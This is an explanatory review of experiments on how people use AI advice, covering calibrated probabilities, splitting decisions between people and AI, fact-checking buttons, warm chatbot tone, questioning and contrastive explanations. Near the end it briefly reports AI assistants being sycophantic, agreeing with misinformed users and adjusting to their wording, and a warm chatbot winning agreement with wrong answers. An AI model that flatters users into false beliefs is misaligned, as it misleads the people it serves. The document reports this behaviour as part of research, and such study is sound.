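They first asked 1,501 Americans to judge 30 statements each, drawn from Wikipedia. About two-thirds of the statements were true. GPT-4o supplied a probability *x* that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these figures so that about 70% of the statements marked 70% really were true. Participants could also search the web. Someone who simply copied the AI would be right with probability

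max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

Participants did better than they would have by copying the AI only when it put the probability between 33% and 69%. When it said 50%, copying it would have been no better than tossing a coin, but participants were right 62% of the time. When the AI was more confident in either direction, copying it would have been more accurate.

The results also showed that hiding the AI's doubts would not help. People's accuracy formed a roughly U-shaped curve when plotted against the percentage they were shown. With such a curve, people do better on average if they see a separate percentage for each statement than if they see one average for all of them. For example, the curve predicts that people will be right 73% of the time when they see 24%, 64% when they see 57%, and 79% when they see 81%. If they know only that about 65% of all the statements are true, they should be right 67%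 of the time.

The researchers then tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | What people learn from the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels (likely false, uncertain, likely true) | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | The exact probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Nothing about the individual statement | 74.7% |
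| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | The exact probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Dividing the work between people and the AI was better than having either do all of it, but also showing people the AI's advice added almost nothing.

This arrangement should also narrow gaps between users. Agarwal and colleagues sorted participants by their performance on the first half of the statements and used the second half to estimate their later performance, which limits regression to the mean. If everyone decided every case with the three-level signal, the better performers would lead by 4.1 points (75.7% against 71.6%). If the AI decided the confident cases and gave its exact probability for the rest, that lead would shrink to 2.5 points. The gap between people who did well and badly on a quiz about the instructions would fall from 3.5 points to 1.8. The gap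 between people classed as overconfident and the rest would also shrink, although the overconfident group was, surprisingly, the more accurate one. These figures are predictions from the first round of the experiment, not results from the second.

The lead shrinks mainly because everyone gets the same answer on the cases the AI decides. The gap narrowed in the same way when less educated workers submitted an AI's business email, and with the same limitation. If a social media platform lets an AI label false posts, a misinformed user sees the same correct label as everyone else, but may not believe it. The statements in this experiment were politically neutral, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that later research could study people with a stake in what is true.

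People in the experiment trusted the AI about as much as they should have, but they made poor use of its advice because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the small tendency to neglect the AI would add 0.1. A design that only tells users how good the AI is would therefore leave most of the problem uncorrected. This agrees with the age-guessing experiment, where telling people the AI's accuracy hardly changed how they used its advice.

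Leaving the final decision to people loses more accuracy as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access classified 86.4% of statements correctly. Agarwal and colleagues predict that people who saw its probabilities before deciding would be right only 83.0% of the time, because they would overrule it too often. Under the best division of work, people would still decide 13.9% of cases, but accuracy would be 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points higher than the model's alone. These predictions rely on the assumption that people would react to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

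### Who uses a button for checking facts

A design can also leave the answer as it is and make it easier to check. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants saw one of four versions:

- no way to check the claim
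- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button for checking the claim that they could ignore
- a button for checking the claim that they had to click before going on

McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that a warning icon lowered trust only among people who clicked. When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants did.

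An optional button therefore leaves about half of users as exposed as before. Those who click may have been more doubtful to begin with, in which case the button explains less of their scepticism. A compulsory check reaches everyone, but few people would put up with one after every answer.

This experiment tested the harm rate, because the assistant was wrong and participants had little reason to believe its claims beforehand. Liao and Sundar measured how credible people found the information, not whether anyone gave up an existing false belief. A misinformed user who gets a correct answer already believes something false, and would need the check to make the true answer more convincing. Every answer in the experiment was false, so it cannot show whether checking does that or just makes people doubt whatever they check.

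Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied what people do when nothing prompts them to check a particular answer. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers, and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Some participants habitually checked the chatbot's answers and others did not. Of the participants, 82 opened ordinary websites (not chatbots or AI summaries) for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. Participants checked the chatbot's right answers about as often as its wrong ones.

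Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict accuracy either. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, such as which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. The answer is a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot sometimes said the *Anopheles* mosquito. Consulting another AI predicted higher accuracy overall, mainly because it was associated with accepting the chatbot's right answers. It was not clearly associated with rejecting wrong ones.

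Yazan and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people tend not to check answers that match their beliefs. If so, misinformed users are least likely to check when a sycophantic assistant agrees with them. They may well check when an assistant contradicts them, but looking things up can also mislead them. Yazan and colleagues describe five earlier experiments in which people who searched online about false or misleading news articles became 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

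Assistants can also include clues in an answer about whether to trust it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves. This is clearer evidence that such clues help people avoid new errors than that they help people give up old ones.

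### A warm tone

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, half of the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used one that gave the same answers with emojis, enthusiasm and a friendly offer to keep talking. After adjusting for differences such as trust in chatbots, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. It had no detectable effect on how often they checked.

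The warm chatbot also didn't clearly make users less accurate when it was wrong. With four options, someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer may choose another wrong one, so some of the people the warm chatbot won over would probably have been wrong anyway.

Warmth appeared to increase agreement with right answers by nearly as much, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). If both effects are real, a warm tone makes people rely more on the chatbot in general. That would help misinformed users when the assistant is accurate and hurt informed users when it isn't.

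Liao and Sundar also found that people were more willing to believe the false health claims when the chatbot was more conversational. But in the experiments on quarrels, a warmer tone did not significantly change people's judgements. People may rely more on tone when they have no view of the facts than when they are judging their own behaviour.

Yazan and colleagues did not record what people believed before they saw the chatbot's answer. The nearest measure was how familiar people felt with each topic. Those who felt more familiar with a topic were right more often when the chatbot was right and wrong more often when it was wrong. They may have half-remembered the popular error that the chatbot repeated. However, the researchers asked about familiarity after each question, so a fluent answer may have made the topic feel more familiar.

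People who knew more about how chatbots work resisted wrong answers better, and this knowledge made no clear difference when the chatbot was right. Forced reflection did not make people selective in this way. However, the link between knowledge and resistance is only a correlation. A friendly chatbot could still be a problem for people without that knowledge.

### Questions instead of answers

An assistant can also try to lead people to find a mistake themselves. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people judged whether the reasoning behind socially divisive statements was logically sound. Some got no help, some got an explanation from an AI that was always correct, and some got the relevant information as a question. Those who got questions recognised flawed reasoning better than either other group.

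A user might argue, "My neighbour fell ill after a vaccination, so vaccines make people ill." An assistant could explain that one case cannot establish a general rule, or it could ask whether one person's illness after a vaccination shows that vaccines make people ill. If it asks, the user has to work out the flaw, and may find a conclusion easier to accept when it feels like their own.

This design seems better suited to misinformed users than a checking button because it doesn't require them to suspect a problem first. But people can recognise a bad argument without giving up the false belief it supports. Someone can agree that the neighbour's illness proves nothing and still think that vaccines are dangerous because of another argument. The main result is also an average over all participants, so it doesn't show whether questions helped people who agreed with a flawed statement as much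 as people who already disliked it.

The type of question an assistant asks matters. People checked an assistant's answers less after it asked about their preferences. Danry and colleagues instead used questions to get people to examine an argument. The chatbot that took people through misleading photo captions step by step also asked questions of this kind, but it improved their discernment only slightly. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a guide for product designers, recommends the technique but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with their own users.

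Questions also take time, and many users want an answer. Someone with chest pain should not have to work through a series of hints. In mathematics, an ordinary chatbot lowered exam results. AI tutors that gave hints instead of solutions avoided that harm but did not improve results.

### Designs aimed at the false belief

Most AI explanations give only the reasons for the AI's answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested contrastive explanations, which predict the answer a person would probably give and explain how the AI's reasoning differs from it. Compared with ordinary explanations, contrastive ones improved people's decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate.

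Of these designs, contrastive explanations come closest to targeting misinformed users. An ordinary explanation might be that antibiotics kill bacteria. A contrastive one would add that many people take them for a cold, but that colds come from viruses, which antibiotics don't affect. Someone with the common misconception learns exactly where it goes wrong. Someone who already knew this gains little, as does someone with an unusual false belief that the AI didn't predict. If most errors on a subject are common ones, contrastive explanations should raise the benefit rate for misinformed users in particular. This is still a prediction, because the experiment measured skill at a decision task.

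In the conversations about conspiracy theories, the AI went further by responding to each person's stated reasons instead of guessing them. An assistant in ordinary use could do something similar by asking for the user's answer first, as one of the forcing designs did, and then explaining how its own answer differs. No study cited here has compared this design with an ordinary assistant for people who began right, those who were unsure and those who were confidently wrong.

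An assistant needs information about users' beliefs to correct them, but that information can also make it agree with them. UK AISI's *Ask Don't Tell* reports that users' wording affects how sycophantic a model is, too. An assistant that asks for people's views could therefore help misinformed users less than one that never asks, unless its developers first make it less sycophantic. Instructing it to use only accurate arguments might also help, since that instruction weakened GPT-4o's case for conspiracy theories.
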